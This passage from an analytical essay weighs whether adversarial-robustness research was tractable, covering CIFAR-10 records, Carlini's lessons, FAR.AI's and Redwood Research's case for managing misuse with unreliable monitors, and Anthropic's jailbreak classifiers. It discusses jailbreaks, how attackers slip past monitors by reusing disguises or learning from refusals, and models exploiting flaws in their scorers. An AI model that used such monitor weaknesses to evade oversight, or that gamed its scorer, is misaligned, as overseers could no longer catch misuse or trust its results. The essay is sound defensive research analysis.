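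In a later post, Cotton-Barratt extends the model from one problem to a field of many, which seems better suited to partial progress. If the problems' difficulties are spread over several orders of magnitude, each doubling of effort should solve about as many problems as the last. According to *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, the more general claim that total progress rises with the logarithm of total effort assumes that a problem's importance and tractability stay constant as resources grow. "Tractability" here means the progress from a given percentage increase in effort, so it can stay constant while the progress from each extra paper falls.

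Comparing the CIFAR-10 record with the size of the literature gives a rough test. From 2020 to 2024, the literature grew from about 3,000 papers to 9,000, or 1.6 doublings, and the record rose by 7.8 points, or about 4.9 points per doubling. If the pattern had continued, the record would have reached about 77% when the literature reached 13,697 papers. It was still 73.71% in the public ranking in April 2026.

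This shortfall is weak evidence against the logarithmic rule, since many newer papers concern language models and the ranking includes only submitted classifiers. Even if the rule holds, it is discouraging, because at 4.9 points per doubling of the number of papers, reaching the projected ceiling of 90% would take about 88,000 papers in total.

Gains in accuracy also do not translate directly into usefulness. The rise from 44% to 74% hardly helps against an attacker who can keep trying new pictures, while a defence that lengthens an attack from minutes to days may help a great deal. Tractability therefore depends on which gains someone counts, and neither model shows which ones to count.

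### Carlini's warning

In his 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini drew a lesson for people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He answered the complaint that he judged his field by its worst papers by discussing its best results. In 2020 he had been fairly optimistic because the CIFAR-10 record was rising roughly linearly and was on course to reach about 90% by the time of the talk. He said it had plateaued instead.

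Progress slowed after 2020, but "plateaued" slightly overstates the slowdown. The record in April 2024 was 73.71%, about eight points above the 2020 figure. At the average rate from 2017 to 2020, it would have reached about 89% by then, or 83% if the rate is measured in log-odds.

Carlini suggested that the field may have chosen too hard a problem, in which the attacker had complete access to the model and could change any pixel. He told alignment researchers "you're going to lose" if solving their problem requires solving adversarial examples along the way, and advised them to choose problems that don't require it.

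The advice follows if adversarial examples really are unsolvable, because solving a problem requires solving every part of it. It is less useful for deciding whether one problem contains another. For example, a developer may want only to make universal jailbreaks rare against attackers who don't have the model's weights. That goal doesn't require worst-case robustness, even though guarding a chatbot that accepts any text seems to include the harder task of resisting every possible input.

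Rando and colleagues, who include Carlini, similarly argue that if researchers can't make progress on carefully defined problems, they have little hope with the vaguer ones that language models present. This is persuasive about understanding, since a vague problem is harder to study. It is less reliable as a prediction about security, because a vague problem may permit defences that the precise one forbids, such as refusing requests or closing accounts. Rando and colleagues accept that complex systems of safeguards have clearly helped to protect users, but object that such systems are difficult to test rigorously and that secrecy may hide serious weaknesses.

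In his Cognitive Revolution interview in early 2025, Carlini said his median prediction was that models would stay about as vulnerable as they were. He therefore wanted people to build systems that tolerate a model's mistakes, much as companies require a second person to review new code. One of his examples was an agent that browses the web inside a program that never lets it type into a password box. No prompt can change that rule, although it could still fail on a website that builds its password box in an unusual way.

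Carlini also discussed cryptography as a field where long failure came before success. AES has no general proof of security, but its designers had learned what to avoid from decades of attacks that broke earlier ciphers. He thought the same process might eventually produce a robust model, except that a model must also be useful, whereas a cipher only has to resist attack. He said he wasn't optimistic, though progress elsewhere in machine learning had been faster than he expected.

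### Other conclusions from the same record

Some alignment researchers rejected small-perturbation work for a different reason. They had seen many research posters with claims that defending against tiny pixel changes would help make advanced AI safe, and they thought almost all of these claims were wrong. One of them argued that adversarial training mainly improves a model's abilities by removing the errors its developers can see, while leaving unnoticed errors in place and possibly adding new ones.

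This criticism is about relevance. A problem can be tractable and still not worth solving. The researcher accepted that adversarial training has a place in a broad set of tools, and presented the suggestion that it adds new errors as a conjecture. The concern about unseen errors has better support, since KataGo learned to resist each attack it was trained against and then lost to other attacks.

In a 2023 article, FAR.AI treated the failures as a reason to plan for vulnerable models. Many proposals for training advanced AI rely on a second model to score or check the first. If the first model is trained to get high scores, it may learn to exploit flaws in the second, as language models do when they find gibberish that a scoring model rates highly. FAR.AI judged robustness research to be crowded, with low to medium tractability. It preferred work on training methods that stay safe when one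 model fails, such as using several kinds of check and limiting what the main model can learn about them.

The article left open the possibility that robustness would be solved later, perhaps once AI systems were valuable enough to attract far more money and could do some of the research themselves. Its recommendation depended only on a substantial chance that the solution would arrive too late. The record of slow progress supports that claim much more easily than it supports the claim that the problem is impossible.

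Eykholt and colleagues reached a similar view of ordinary security in October 2024. They described the field as at an impasse, with "train more" as the best available advice, and wanted developers to protect the whole system with several layers of defense.

Others continued to treat robustness as a priority. In December 2023, supporters of more research argued that language models had received much less of this work than image classifiers. They added that a company can monitor its users, block some of them and respond to new attacks. On this view, a defence that stops only unskilled attackers still has value. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists robustness as an unsolved problem. It cites a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, and calls for better red-teaming, larger-scale adversarial training and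 new algorithms.

Sixty thousand successful attacks show that the models were vulnerable, but we can't tell how fast they were improving without knowing how many attempts were made and how much effort each one took. The stronger argument for continued work is that the later problem had different rules and a much shorter history.

### Managing misuse with unreliable monitors

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, published in January 2024 by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, made the most detailed early case for working around weak adversarial robustness. It argued that a company could prevent catastrophic misuse even if its models were no more robust than GPT-4 or Claude 2.

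The argument assumes that someone who lacks the expertise to build a biological weapon would need at least hundreds of answers. The company would therefore have many chances to catch them. For biology, Redwood Research proposed to:

- remove dangerous biology from the main model's training data and offer a separate model to users who need it;
- require those users to prove their identity, so that they can't easily open new accounts;
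- run several different monitors on their conversations;
- have experts read the most suspicious exchanges, then ban attackers and report them to the authorities.

Suppose misuse takes 100 queries, and the monitors catch each one 5% of the time while sending 0.1% of harmless queries to a human reviewer. The chance of catching the user at least once is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. These monitors could be adequate here, though they would be of little use if one answer were enough for misuse.

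Like the calculations about layered classifiers, this result assumes independence, in this case between queries. In the extreme case, the monitors always catch 5% of disguises and never catch the rest, so an attacker who reuses one disguise has a 5% chance of being caught whether they send one query or 100. Redwood Research hoped to avoid this by varying the monitors and by banning people before they could find a reliable disguise. It also proposed a test in which biology and language-model experts would try to send about 50 varied dangerous queries without being caught. This would measure the overall chance of being caught without assuming that the queries are independent.

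The number of dangerous answers an attacker needs matters too. Redwood Research says that between 1 and 30 very good answers could be enough, though it thinks this less likely. The same monitors would catch a user who made 10 queries only 40% of the time. If 200 attackers each had a 0.6% chance of escaping, about one would get through on average. Redwood Research proposed tightening the safeguards or closing the service if several serious attempts came to light.

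Critics pointed out that robust monitors would still make the plan cheaper. If a reviewer earned $5 an hour and spent 15 seconds on each message, checking a user's 300 monthly messages would cost $6.25, a large share of a $20 subscription. A robust monitor would let the company review far fewer messages. Robustness was therefore still useful, but the company no longer had to solve it before offering a service.

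Anthropic's 2025 classifiers followed part of this reasoning. They too rely on attackers needing many detailed answers, but they block replies as the model writes them. Redwood Research had noted that immediate refusals let an attacker learn from each failure. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge could do this, so the challenge tested the classifiers without the identity checks and bans that the 2024 proposal relied on heavily.

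### What someone could have known at the time

By the end of 2018, the published evidence showed that many defences had failed their first serious test and that adversarial training had held up. Gilmer and colleagues had also shown how poorly small pixel changes matched real attacks. This evidence justified distrusting new claims and questioning the rules of the problem, but not calling the problem intractable, because the failed defences relied on so few distinct ideas. Someone who gave up then would have missed the fastest progress on record, from 44% in 2017 to 66% in 2020.

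By 2021 there were more than 3,000 papers in the field, and Tramèr and colleagues had broken thirteen more defences. Adversarial training, the best method, needed ever more data and larger networks. A reader could reasonably have predicted slow gains from it, but the forecasting contest showed that even this prediction would have been too optimistic at first. The record still gave no basis for predicting progress on problems with different rules, because hardly anyone had tested defences for them.

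An early sign of the difference came from language models. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a classifier on inputs people had found that fooled it. After the first rounds of training, people had more trouble finding new ones. FAR.AI's 2023 article cited the experiment as evidence that models remain exploitable after such training. Both readings are fair, because the classifier still had weaknesses but finding one took more work. The later chatbot tests measured the same kind of improvement.

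By the end of 2024, progress on CIFAR-10 had clearly slowed, and Bartoldson and colleagues had estimated that scaling up the existing method would take an impractical amount of compute. Together, these findings made a strong case against more work of the same kind. Redwood Research and Eykholt and colleagues had explained why a layered system might succeed where a single model had failed, but nobody could tell from published results how long such a system would withstand a large group of paid attackers.

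Cotton-Barratt's model shows why that gap in knowledge was worth closing. Suppose that layered defences for language models were a separate problem with the same cap of 10 million papers, and that researchers had written only 100 on it by 2024. The next paper would then have been about 55 times as likely to solve it as the next paper on the image problem, which already had about 9,000, was to solve that one. The 100 is a guess, and the two problems overlap, so the true advantage was probably smaller. But in the model, any number below 9,000 would still favour layered defences. A long record of failure is therefore a reason to look for neglected versions of a problem as well as to leave the crowded one.

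### What the later defences owe to the earlier work

If the image research made the later defences possible, it was more valuable than the accuracy record suggests. Its clearest contribution was to testing. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, adaptive attacks defeated more than 50 defences from leading machine learning venues. Researchers learned from those failures to state a threat model, tell the attacker how the defence works and avoid relying on a fixed list of attacks. Anthropic told its paid red-teamers how its classifiers worked, and it began work on the second version by searching for attacks on the first.

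These habits come partly from other fields. Cryptographers had long assumed that an attacker knows the system, and software companies paid people to find flaws before anyone applied the practice to chatbots. The image research showed that machine learning needed the same discipline, and it added specific warnings, one of which applies directly to language models. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence can score almost perfectly if it filters replies with a model similar to the one that grades the test, because the two share blind spots. Anthropic used its own models for both filtering and grading.

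The defences themselves drew less on earlier robustness research. Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers on harmful requests rewritten in the style of jailbreaks, which resembles adversarial training. Input screening goes back to the detectors of 2017. But the classifiers have no certified bound, and they show little influence from the years of work on image generators, network designs and pixel bounds.

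The classifiers owe a great deal to better language models. A language model wrote their training examples from a list of rules, and the classifiers began as language models that could already follow the meaning of a conversation. The 2017 detectors were built without anything comparable. They looked for statistical traces of tampering in a picture, and an attacker could remove those traces and still get the picture mislabeled.

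Better models alone don't explain the gains, though. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also capable, and FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for both cheaply. AISI attributed the differences between systems mostly to how much their developers had invested in safeguards. Capable language models seem to have made layered classifiers possible, but it took sustained work on attacks and repairs to make them effective.

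No experiment can separate these causes, because nobody can repeat the past decade without the image research, but the dates give some guidance. Researchers had published the main lessons about testing by 2020, when the literature had about 3,000 papers. The later defences therefore justify much of the early work on attacks and evaluation, but they do much less to justify the thousands of papers that followed, except those that studied new threats or tested defences that people had begun to use.
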